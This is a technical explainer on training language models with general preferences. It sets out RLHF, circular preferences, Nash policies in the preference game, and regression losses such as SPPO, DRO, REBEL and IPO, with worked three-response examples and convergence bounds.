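# Aligning language models with general preferences by solving a sequence of reward-based problems

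## Preferences that no single reward can represent, and the game they define

The last stage of training a language model usually relies on comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard method turns these choices into a reward, one number for every answer, and trains the model to score highly. Alignment with general preferences is a family of methods for cases where no reward can represent these choices, for instance because most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These methods treat training as a game between two copies of the model and look for a model that no rival beats more than half the time. They find or approximate it by solving a series of ordinary reward problems, changing the reward from one problem to the next.

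### Training on a reward

A policy π is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and multiplying the token probabilities gives π(y|x), the probability of response y to prompt x. Most of the theory treats a whole response as a single choice.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard route from comparisons to a policy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on good example answers, which yields the reference policy π_ref. Raters then compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward r(x,y) to their choices. In one of the survey's examples the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised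 checking the latest sources, and the rater preferred the second answer. In the last stage a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy that maximises

average r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the responses that π gives to them. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average under π of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π shifts towards responses that π_ref rarely gives. The number β > 0 sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for charging it: the reward model is accurate only near the text on which developers trained it, and without the penalty a policy can collapse onto single high-reward answers.

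This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π_opt into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at most zero and reaches zero only when π equals π_opt. An extra β of reward therefore multiplies a response's odds against any other response by e, about 2.72. With a tiny β nearly all the probability moves to the best-scoring response, and with a huge β the policy stays at π_ref. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since it sums over every possible response, so training only approximates the solution.

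### Why one reward forces a ranking

To get from choices to a reward, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write P(y ≻ y′ | x) for the probability that a comparison of y and y′ goes to y. The model sets

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, two points to 88% and four points to 98%. Developers pick the r that makes the observed choices most probable. Only differences in reward matter, so adding a constant to every response's reward does not change these probabilities. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced to avoid a separate reward model, makes the same assumption.

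The assumption rules out cycles. If A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time, then A has a higher reward than C and must beat it more than half the time. The assumption also determines A's exact win rate over C, because the reward gaps add up and the odds multiply. If A beats B two times in three and B beats C two times in three, A must beat C four times in five. A weaker requirement is that A's win rate over C be at least as high as either of the other two. Statisticians call this strong stochastic transitivity, and *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) lists it as a property of the Bradley-Terry model. According to the same review, systematic cycles arise when objects have more than one aspect of interest and different aspects decide different comparisons.

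Pooling the preferences of people who disagree can also produce circular preferences, even when no individual's preferences are circular. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, and two groups of raters. Each group's preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly. The first group assigns A, B and C the rewards 1, 2 and 3, and the second assigns them 5, 3 and 1.

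| Comparison | First group | Second group | 60/40 mixture | 50/50 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.514 | 0.575 |
| B over C | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.514 | 0.575 |
| C over A | 0.881 | 0.018 | 0.536 | 0.449 |

When the first group supplies 60% of the judgements, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This happens because σ flattens as the reward gap grows. When A is compared with B, or B with C, the second group chooses its preferred response 88% of the time and the first group only 73%, so the second group's preference wins even though the group is smaller. Between A and C, both groups' reward gaps double. The second group is already close to unanimous and gains only ten points, while the first gains fifteen. Because the first group supplies 60% of the judgements, that is enough to reverse the result.

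An even split produces no circle, since A beats both of the others, but no Bradley-Terry model fits it either. A beats B and B beats C 57.5% of the time each, so the model would require A to beat C about 65% of the time, while the mixture gives 55%. A population's preferences can therefore form a consistent ranking and still not fit the model. How often real raters produce circles is an empirical question, and the circle in this example is weak, with majorities of 51% to 54%.

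### The preference game

A general preference is specified by the probabilities P(y ≻ y′ | x) without assuming a reward, and the only requirement is that P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y | x). During training, these probabilities come from a preference oracle, which may be people, a preference model or a mixture of reward models. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) point out in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that without a reward, "optimal policy" has no meaning in the usual sense.

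Win rates can replace the single reward. The win rate P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that policy π's answer to a randomly drawn prompt beats policy π′'s answer. In the preference game, two players each pick a policy, and each receives its win rate against the other minus one half, so the payoffs sum to zero. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing policy alone. A Nash policy forms an equilibrium with a copy of itself.

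Such a policy, π_N, wins at least half the time against every rival. It wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself, because swapping the two copies changes nothing. If some rival won more than half the time against π_N, either player could gain by switching to that rival, and the pair would not be an equilibrium.

A Nash policy always exists if the set of responses is finite and players may randomise. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Let v be the highest payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the other does. By the theorem, the other player can hold them to v. Payoffs sum to zero, so a player who does this guarantees −v for themselves. The game is the same from both sides, so neither player can guarantee more than v. Therefore −v is at most v, which means v is at least zero. If both players guarantee v, their payoffs still sum to zero, so v is also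 at most zero. Hence v is zero, and some policy guarantees a payoff of zero, which means that no policy beats it more than half the time.

A policy's exploitability gap measures how far it is from this standard. The gap is the win rate of the best opponent against the policy, minus one half. It is zero for a Nash policy and at most one half. The best opponent need not randomise, because a randomised opponent's win rate on each prompt is an average over its responses, and at least one of those responses does as well as the average.

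Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, trace the idea to voting theory. Germain Kreweras proposed a version in 1965 that uses only which side has the majority, and Peter Fishburn proposed one in 1984 that also uses the size of the majority. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, arrived at the idea while studying systems that learn from duels, such as a search engine that shows a user two rankings mixed together. They named the solution a von Neumann winner. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, made it the goal of fine-tuning language models, and the name Nash policy comes from that line of work.

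The game is easy to solve when there is a Condorcet winner, a term from voting theory for a response that beats every other response more than half the time. The Nash policy then always gives that response, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) presents this property as a reason to use the Nash policy for alignment. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest reward is the Condorcet winner (ties aside), so maximising the reward without a penalty leads to the same policy as solving the game. The two policies can differ when the model fails. If there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties, every response loses to some other response, so the Nash policy has to randomise.

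### A game with three responses

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues test training algorithms on a game small enough to solve by hand. It has one prompt and three responses, a, b and c. Response b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. Each entry below is the row's win rate against the column.

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
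| b | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Subtracting one half leaves the margins: 0.4 for b over a, 0.4 for c over b, and 0.3 for a over c. Suppose a policy gives the three responses with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c. The margin of each response against that policy is then

- a: 0.3 p_c − 0.4 p_b
- b: 0.4 p_a − 0.4 p_c
- c: 0.4 p_b − 0.3 p_a

At a Nash policy none of these can be positive. Their average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is the policy's margin against itself, which is zero, so every response it uses must have a margin of zero. The policy must also use all three responses. If it used only two, the stronger of them would have a positive margin against it, and if it used only one, another response would beat it. Setting the three lines to zero gives p_a = p_c from the second and p_b = ¾ p_a from the third. The probabilities sum to one, so the only Nash policy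 is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11).

When three responses beat each other in a circle, each gets a weight proportional to the margin between the *other two*. Here b gets the least weight because the margin between a and c is the smallest. Kreweras's majority-only version would ignore the sizes of the margins and give each response one third.

A Bradley-Terry reward does badly on this game. Fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, it gives a, b and c rewards of about −0.13, 0 and 0.13. It predicts that c beats a 57% of the time, but c actually beats a only 20% of the time. A policy that maximises this reward without a penalty always answers c, so an opponent that always answers a beats it 80% of the time. The ranking also depends on which policy generated the responses being compared. If that policy answers a 60% of the time, b 10% and c 30%, the same fit puts b first and c last. Munos and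 colleagues prove that, in general, a fitted reward depends on the policy that generated its training data. They contrast it with a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the winner, which has essentially no such dependence.

The 50% guarantee holds only on average. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) states that, in voting, a candidate drawn at random from the equilibrium beats each other candidate for a majority of voters *in expectation*. Single draws can lose badly. The Nash policy above answers b three times in eleven, and each of those answers loses nine times in ten to an opponent that answers c. The policy also doesn't take advantage of weak opponents. In this game it wins exactly half the time against every opponent, including one that always answers b, which a policy of always answering c would beat 90% of the time. A Nash policy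 can therefore have a lower win rate against one fixed baseline than a policy with a large exploitability gap.

The guarantee also depends on which responses are available. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues restrict the game to responses that the initial policy can produce, so if all of those are false, the Nash policy gives false answers too. A policy that can choose separately for each prompt gets the guaranteed 50% on every prompt. A network that cannot adjust each prompt independently may get it only on average.

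Another limit is that the solution depends on whose preferences enter the game. Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy is less sensitive to this than a reward maximiser. In their example, three types of people exist in nearly equal numbers. Each type has a firm view on one pair of responses and is indifferent about the other two pairs, and the firm views form a cycle. If one type is rarer by a small amount ε, the Nash policy shifts slightly, to probabilities 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 − ε. The reward maximiser always gives the first response, and if ε turns negative it jumps to always giving the second. However, this jump occurs because the reward is maximised without a penalty. With the KL penalty, such small differences in reward would barely move the policy from π_ref.

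Nash policies can also jump. In the mixture of two groups from *COMAL*, the circle exists only while the first group's share is between about 55.9% and 62.2%. Below that range, the Nash policy always answers A. At 60%, it answers A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.22, 0.57 and 0.22. Near the top of the range it answers B almost always, and just above the range it always answers C. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports the same sensitivity in comparison data. The English-language part of the data has a Condorcet winner, while the Spanish-language part has an equilibrium that mixes several alternatives. Small changes in how the groups are weighted move the equilibrium even when no majority changes direction. In the two-group example, a policy that is right for a slightly different population loses only a little, because no majority inside the range reaches 56%.

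In the experiments of Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues on the three-response game, every algorithm starts from the policy that gives a, b and c probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Against this policy, a wins 39% of the time, b wins 46%, and c wins 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 64%, so the starting policy is not an equilibrium and has an exploitability gap of 0.14. A policy that always answers c would beat the starting policy but have a larger gap of 0.30, because a beats c 80% of the time.

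## The single subproblem: using the win rate against a fixed opponent as a reward

In the preference game a response has no value of its own, because its chance of winning depends on what the opponent answers. Training becomes simpler if the opponent stays the same for a while. Let μ be a fixed opponent policy, and define

g_μ(x,y) = the average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) over responses y′ from μ.

The win rate of a response y against a fixed opponent μ is the chance that y beats a response from μ. Each response has a single win rate, so it can serve as a reward. A policy's win rate against μ is the average of this reward over the policy's own responses, so maximising the average reward also maximises the policy's win rate.

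The win rate against a fixed opponent works as a reward even when preferences are circular, and it doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model. In the three-response game, an opponent that always answers a gives a, b and c the rewards 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, so b is the best response. Against an opponent that always answers b, the best response is c, with a reward of 0.9. Against one that always answers c, it is a, with 0.8. Each opponent produces a consistent ranking, and the circle appears only when the opponent changes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ranking would be the same against every opponent, because g_μ would be the average of σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) over μ's answers y′, which increases with r(x,y) for any μ.

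### The proximal step

The reward is valid only for the opponent μ, so it would be risky to maximise it without restraint. Always answering c, for instance, is best against the starting policy of the three-response game but raises the exploitability gap. The update therefore includes a penalty for leaving the current policy π_t. It chooses the policy π that maximises

average g_μ(x,y) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t).

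This is the RLHF objective with the win rate in place of the learned reward, π_t in place of π_ref, and 1/η in place of β. Liu and colleagues point out the same equivalence from the other side: the RLHF objective is one step of the multiplicative weights update, a standard algorithm for solving games. The exact solution carries over too:

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp(η g_μ(x,y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(η g_μ(x,y)) over responses from π_t. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so one step can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^η. A Bradley-Terry reward has no such limit.

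Adding a constant to every win rate doesn't change the solution, because Z(x) absorbs it. Some papers therefore subtract one half. Others use 2P − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1 and makes the step twice as large for the same η.

The opponent μ and the policy π_t in the penalty can differ. In self-play, the most common arrangement, both are the current policy. The win rates then average exactly one half under π_t, because a policy wins half the time on average against a copy of itself.

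With three responses, it is possible to compute the step by hand. Liu and colleagues use η = 0.3 in their experiments on the three-response game. Starting from their initial policy and using it as the opponent as well, one step looks like this:

| Response | Current probability | Win rate | exp(0.3 × win rate) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.39 | 1.124 | 0.2248 | 0.193 |
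| b | 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.148 | 0.5740 | 0.494 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.64 | 1.212 | 0.3635 | 0.313 |

The products sum to Z = 1.1623, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. Only c has a win rate above one half and gains probability. The new policy beats the old one 50.3% of the time. Its exploitability gap barely changes, from 0.1400 to 0.1395, and c is still the best response to it.

A larger η raises the win rate against the old policy but does not shrink the gap. With η = 10, the step gives a policy of about (0.041, 0.207, 0.752), which beats the old one 59% of the time. But an opponent that always answers a now beats the new policy 64% of the time, so the gap is 0.143. One step solves the problem of beating μ, and whether a series of steps approaches the Nash policy is a separate question.

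### Reinforcement learning with the win rate as reward

A language model has far too many possible responses to list in a table like this, so training has to approximate the step. Liu and colleagues observe that many existing alignment algorithms already do this and are largely interchangeable for this purpose.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual algorithm for RLHF. It samples responses from the policy, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a baseline learned by a second network. Here the score is the win rate minus the response's share of the KL penalty, (1/η) · log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)). To reuse a batch of samples after the policy has changed, PPO weights each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old probability, and clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1.

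Clipping is not a substitute for the KL penalty. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) note in *REBEL* that it stops the gradient on a response whose ratio has left the band, but does not guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one. Clipping also applies the same band to every response, whereas a KL penalty lets some probabilities change a lot if the total change stays small.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, avoids the baseline network by comparing responses to the same prompt with each other. Liu and colleagues adapt it to preferences by sampling a group of G responses and using each response's average win rate within the group, including a tie with itself, as its reward. Suppose the starting policy of the three-response game produces the group b, b, c, a. The win rates within the group are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.375, while the true values are 0.46, 0.46, 0.64 and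 0.39. The group's average is always one half, because every pair of members contributes p to one and 1 − p to the other. One half is therefore the baseline, and no network has to be trained to estimate it.

GRPO can differ from the subproblem in two ways. The original version divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a group with win rates between 0.49 and 0.51 can move the policy as much as one with win rates between 0.1 and 0.9. In effect, η varies from prompt to prompt. Liu and colleagues also allow a version without this division, which is closer to the proximal step. Their algorithm also samples each new group from the latest policy, so the opponent changes during training. To solve the subproblem as stated here, a developer would have to keep sampling opponents from the old policy.

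Gokul Swamy and colleagues had earlier used PPO and a similar algorithm to maximise win rates in robotic and game tasks. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* that such algorithms are hard to run stably on large language models, and propose a simple regression instead.

### Regression and the unknown constant

Taking logarithms of the exact solution gives

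log(π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) = η g_μ(x,y) − log Z(x).

The left-hand side is easy to compute for any response, since a language model can compute the probability of a given text. If we knew the right-hand side, we could train the policy to satisfy the equation by ordinary least squares. We can estimate the win rate from samples, but the difficulty is log Z(x), which is one unknown number for each prompt. SPPO, DRO and REBEL differ mainly in how they deal with it.

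SPPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, replaces log Z(x) by η/2. The policy then minimises the average over responses from π_t of

[log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − η(g_μ(x,y) − ½)]².

A response that wins half the time should keep its probability, and one that wins more often should gain probability. Wu and colleagues justify using the constant e^(η/2) for Z(x) by assuming that one response in each pair always beats the other, with the winner chosen by a fair coin flip. Z(x) then approaches e^(η/2) as the number of samples grows. But under this assumption every response also wins half its comparisons, so the update leaves all probabilities unchanged.

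The constant η/2 is generally too small. The win rates average one half under π_t and the exponential function is convex, so log Z(x) is at least η/2. For small η the shortfall is about η²/2 times the variance of the win rates. In the worked example with η = 0.3, log Z is 0.1504 instead of 0.15, which makes no practical difference. With η = 10 it is 5.48 instead of 5, and the target probability of c is 1.22, which no policy can reach. The least-squares fit is about (0.061, 0.285, 0.654), while the exact step gives (0.041, 0.207, 0.752), so in this case the constant weakens the step but keeps its direction.

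In practice, the nominal η may be a poor guide to the size of the step. Wu and colleagues train with η = 1000, so the target for a response with a win rate of 0.9 is a log-ratio of 400. But a probability cannot exceed one, so the log-ratio cannot exceed −log π_t(y|x), which will often be below 400 for an answer of a few hundred tokens. In those cases the network can move towards its target but cannot reach it. Each round ends after one pass through about 20,000 prompts, and this probably affects how far the policy moves more than η does.

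DRO learns the constant instead. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, introduce a value function V(x), a network that sees only the prompt, and minimise the average of

[r(x,y) − V(x) − (1/η) · log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x))]²

over both π and V. With the win rate as r, the right value of V(x) is log Z(x)/η. They prove that the exact step and this value together form the only optimum, provided that the training data cover every response that π_t can produce. The proof is short. If the loss is zero, then π(y|x) equals π_t(y|x) · exp(η(r(x,y) − V(x))) for every response. These probabilities must sum to one, and only one value of V(x) makes them do so. Training can therefore adjust π and V independently, without enforcing the link between them.

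Richemond and colleagues also bound the damage from a wrong V, and their result applies to SPPO's constant as well. Suppose that V is fixed and that π is the best policy for it. The logarithm of the ratio between π and the correct policy is then at most 2η times the largest value of

|V_π(x) − V(x)| · |1 − π(y|x)/ν(y|x)|,

where V_π is the value function that fits π best and ν is the policy that generated the data. If π stays close to ν, the second factor is near zero and the error in V hardly matters. This explains why the constant is harmless at η = 0.3 and not at η = 10.

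The baseline affects the solution here, not just the gradient noise as in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the samples come from ν rather than from the policy being trained. Richemond and colleagues developed DRO for ratings of single responses, such as a thumbs-up, where the typical reward may differ a lot between prompts. Self-play win rates average one half on every prompt, so a constant baseline is easier to justify there.

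REBEL removes the constant by subtraction. Gao and colleagues take two responses y and y′ to the same prompt and subtract one equation from the other, which cancels log Z(x). The policy minimises the average of

[(1/η) · (log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x))) − (g_μ(x,y) − g_μ(x,y′))]².

If this is zero for all pairs, the log-ratio equals η g_μ(x,y) plus a number that depends only on the prompt. Because probabilities sum to one, that number is determined, and the policy is the exact result of the step. Gao and colleagues started with ordinary rewards and extended the method to general preferences in an appendix.

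Wu and colleagues object that a loss on differences controls only the gap between two responses. With a single pair per prompt, both responses can become less probable as long as the probability of the worse one falls further. They cite a finding by Arka Pal and colleagues that direct preference optimisation (DPO) lowers the probability of the losing response while barely changing that of the winning one. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody has compared. SPPO avoids this by setting a separate target for each response, but it uses a constant that is slightly wrong. The objection weakens as the number of responses per prompt grows, because the gaps between all responses completely determine the policy.

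### Learning the step from win-lose pairs

The methods so far need an estimate of each response's win rate. Identity preference optimisation, or IPO, which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, needs only pairs of responses and a record of which one won. The training data come from drawing two responses independently from μ and asking the preference oracle once. Write h(y) = log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) for the change in a response's log-probability. The loss for a pair is then

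[h(winner) − h(loser) − η/2]².

At first sight this has nothing to do with win rates, since every winner has the same target. The win rates emerge from averaging. Take two responses y and y′, let p = P(y ≻ y′ | x), and let d = h(y) − h(y′). With probability p the winner is y and the loss is (d − η/2)². Otherwise the loss is (d + η/2)². The average is

p(d − η/2)² + (1 − p)(d + η/2)² = [d − η(p − ½)]² + a term that does not depend on d.

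So IPO fits the difference d to η times the margin by which y beats y′. Now average over all the opponents y′ that y meets, and set the derivative with respect to h(y) to zero. This gives

h(y) = η(g_μ(x,y) − ½) + the average of h under μ.

The last term is the same for every response, so the minimiser satisfies

π(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp(+η g_μ(x,y)),

which is the proximal step. Liu and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign in the exponent. The plus is correct, since a minus would lower the probability of the responses that win most. They also identify the minimiser with the proximal step in the same sentence, and that step has a plus.

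The three-response game shows how averaging affects a cycle of preferences. With η = 0.3, the targets for d are 0.12 for b over a, 0.12 for c over b, and 0.09 for a over c. These targets add up to 0.33, but the three differences must add up to zero for any policy, so no policy can match all the targets. With the starting policy as the opponent, the best fit has differences of 0.021, 0.054 and −0.075. The last has the opposite sign to its target, so the policy shifts from a towards c, although a beats c 80% of the time. This is because half of the opponent's answers are b, which beats a 90% of the time and loses to c 90% of the time.

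The derivation requires both responses to be drawn independently from μ. Many experiments, including those of Liu and colleagues on language models, instead generate five responses per prompt and keep only the best and the worst. IPO then no longer averages over the opponent's answers in the right proportions, and its minimiser can differ from the proximal step. The exact equation behind DRO and REBEL holds for each response separately, so selecting responses changes how heavily the fit weights each one but not its ideal solution.

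DPO uses the same kind of data as IPO, with the loss

−log σ((1/η) · [h(winner) − h(loser)]).

This fits a Bradley-Terry model in the usual way, with h/η as the reward. If the Bradley-Terry model holds with reward r, the minimiser is h = ηr plus a constant, so DPO computes a proximal step whose reward is r. Even then, this step differs from the one for the win rate. Both rewards rank the responses the same way, but near a tie a reward gap of 0.1 corresponds to a win-rate gap of about 0.025, so DPO's step is roughly four times as large for the same η.

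If the Bradley-Terry model does not hold, no reward r matches the preferences, and DPO fits the closest one for the pairs it has. DPO also has no finite optimum when one response always wins, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens. For such a pair, IPO has a finite target of η/2.

The next table shows the result of one step from the starting policy of the three-response game, with that policy as the opponent. It assumes unlimited data and a policy that can be any distribution over the three responses. Each cell lists the probabilities of a, b and c.

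| Method | η = 0.3 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact step (also DRO, REBEL, IPO) | 0.193, 0.494, 0.313 | 0.041, 0.207, 0.752 |
| SPPO with the constant η/2 | 0.193, 0.494, 0.313 | 0.061, 0.285, 0.654 |
| DPO | 0.172, 0.472, 0.356 | 0.000, 0.001, 0.999 |

For the regularised version of the game, another loss called INPO extends IPO in the same spirit.

### Estimating the win rate

Nobody can compute g_μ exactly for a language model, so the reward is an estimate. Wu and colleagues sample K responses per prompt from the current policy and have a preference model compare them all with each other, which takes on the order of K² queries. The estimate for each response is its average win probability over the K samples, including a tie with itself. The tie pulls the estimate towards one half, so on average the estimated margin over one half is (K−1)/K times the true margin, or 80% of it for K = 5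 and 50% for K = 2. This bias has the same effect as a smaller η, so it is harmless.

Noise is a more serious problem. In the three-response game, c beats the starting policy 64% of the time. Estimating this win rate from four random opponents gives a standard error of 0.24 if the oracle gives only yes-or-no answers. If it gives probabilities, only the choice of opponents is random, and the standard error is 0.14. The true win rates of c and b differ by 0.18, so four comparisons on a single prompt are often not enough to tell which response is better.

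The estimate enters the regression target linearly, and least squares fits the average of a noisy target, so errors that average to zero slow training without changing the function it fits. But Z(x) involves exp(η g_μ), and the exponential of a noisy estimate is too large on average. With η in the hundreds, whichever response happened to get the highest estimate would dominate the sum. This is a good reason to avoid estimating Z(x), which also takes extra queries.

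IPO uses the noisiest kind of data, a single yes-or-no answer per pair of responses. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient of IPO's online version matches a policy gradient in which each response in the pair serves as the other's baseline.

Wu and colleagues tested how much the number of samples, K, matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with K = 2 and K = 5 and evaluated both versions on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. After three rounds, the win rate was 28.2% for K = 2 and 31.0% for K = 5. After a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, the two were almost equal, at 28.3% and 28.5%. They conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in the estimate.

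The test is weaker than it looks because both runs generated five responses and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, so all five influenced the choice of training data even with K = 2. This selection also biases the estimated win rates. The highest-scoring response was compared only with the four that scored below it, so its estimated win rate is higher than it would be against fresh opponents.

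More samples cannot correct errors in the preference model. Wu and colleagues use PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters that takes both responses as input and can represent circular preferences. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) finds that PairRM often gives extreme win probabilities to pairs of responses with almost the same meaning. SPPO treats these probabilities as exact targets, so it pushes the probabilities of near-identical texts far apart. Chen and colleagues blame this for the performance decline they see as SPPO training continues.

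Their remedy is to multiply each margin over one half by 1 − S, where S is the similarity between the two responses according to a separate text-embedding model. They also add a term that keeps the policy's internal representations of the two responses apart. Since S is the same whichever response comes first, the adjusted probabilities of a pair still add up to one and define a preference game, but it is a different game with its own Nash policy. Similarly worded responses can also differ in quality. If two solutions to a mathematical problem differ in a single digit, the adjustment would suppress a justified preference between them.

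Like reward models, preference models can be inaccurate on unfamiliar responses. *RSPO* (2025) raises this problem with SPPO, because the policy can move far from the reference policy π_ref after several rounds. The KL penalty in the proximal step does little to prevent that drift, because it measures distance from the current policy, not from π_ref.

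## Repeating the subproblem against the latest policy: the average converges, the last policy does not

A single proximal step produces a policy that beats the old one. The simplest way to continue is to make the new policy the opponent and take another step. Every round then has the same form:

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp(η g_t(x,y)) / Z_t(x),

where g_t(x,y) is the win rate of response y against the current policy π_t. This is self-play by multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, and Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed in the 1990s that it solves zero-sum games.

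Multiplying the updates of rounds 1 to T together gives

π_{T+1}(y|x) ∝ π_1(y|x) · exp(η · [g_1(x,y) + … + g_T(x,y)]).

The latest policy is therefore the result of one proximal step of size ηT from the initial policy, with the average of all earlier policies as the opponent. As T grows, tiny differences in win rates against that average can change the latest policy a lot.

### The guarantee for the average policy

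The average policy picks one of π_1, …, π_T at random for each prompt and answers with it. An opponent's win rate against this mixture is the average of its win rates against the T policies. To bound it, take any opponent π and use the update formula to see how far π lies from the trained policy before and after a step:

KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π ‖ π_t) − η · P(π ≻ π_t) + log Z_t.

(With several prompts, each term is an average over them.) Beating the current policy often therefore pulls the next policy towards π. The last term is small. Z_t is the average of exp(η g_t) under π_t, and the win rates lie between 0 and 1 and average one half, so a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, gives log Z_t ≤ η/2 + η²/8. Rearranging,

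η · [P(π ≻ π_t) − ½] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) + η²/8.

Now add up the T rounds. Each KL term on the right cancels with one from the next round, which leaves at most KL(π ‖ π_1) + Tη²/8. Dividing by ηT gives

P(π ≻ average policy) − ½ ≤ KL(π ‖ π_1)/(ηT) + η/8.

This holds for every opponent, including the best one, so it bounds the exploitability gap. The first term shrinks with more rounds and the second with a smaller step size. If the number of rounds T is known in advance, the best step size is √(8·KL/T), and the bound becomes √(KL/(2T)).

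In the three-response game, the opponent with the largest KL from the initial policy is the one that always answers *a*, at log(1/0.2) = 1.61. With η = 0.3, the bound on the gap after 100 rounds is 0.054 + 0.0375 = 0.091, while the initial policy has a gap of 0.14. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 takes about 8,000 rounds with η = 0.04.

The bound is worse for language models because any particular long answer has a tiny initial probability. If an answer's log-probability is −200, it takes 10,000 rounds to guarantee that an opponent that always gives that answer has an advantage of at most 0.1. An opponent that draws N responses from the initial policy and submits the best requires fewer rounds. Its KL is at most log N, which is 6.9 for N = 1,000, so 345 rounds are enough for the same guarantee. Published runs on language models are far shorter. Wu and colleagues trained for three rounds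 and Liu and colleagues for 18. After 18 rounds, the bound for the best-of-1,000 opponent is still 0.44, close to the maximum possible advantage of 0.5.

### Why the average is impractical

Using the average policy requires storing every checkpoint and loading a randomly chosen one for each prompt. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 8,000 checkpoints would take up about 128 terabytes. Averaging the networks' weights does not produce the average policy, because a network's output probabilities are not linear in its weights. Developers could train one network to imitate the average policy, but this adds a training stage that introduces its own errors.

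*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) calls it unrealistic to deploy the mixture and suggests using the checkpoint that does best on validation data. The theory gives no guarantee for that checkpoint, since the policy with the highest win rate against one fixed baseline can still have a large exploitability gap.

### Why the last policy moves away

The same identity shows what happens to the latest policy. Suppose that the Nash policy π_N uses every response. As in the three-response game, every response must then have a margin of zero against it, so every policy wins exactly half the time against π_N, and P(π_N ≻ π_t) = ½. Putting π_N in place of π gives

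KL(π_N ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π_N ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − η/2.

The win rates average one half, so log Z_t is at least η/2 by Jensen's inequality, and the distance to the Nash policy therefore never decreases. It stays the same only if all responses have the same win rate against π_t, in which case π_t is already a Nash policy.

In the three-response game, the KL divergence from the Nash policy to the starting policy is 0.12204, and one step with η = 0.3 raises it to 0.12245. The exploitability gap falls slightly in the same step, but the KL divergence keeps growing in later steps.

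Even an increase this small accumulates. Close to the Nash policy, a linear approximation of the update shows that the policy spirals outward for any positive η. With η = 0.3, the policy goes once around the Nash policy in about 100 steps, and the KL divergence grows by 0.39% per step, or by nearly half per circuit. Making η ten times smaller cuts the growth to about 4% per circuit, but a circuit then takes 1,000 steps.

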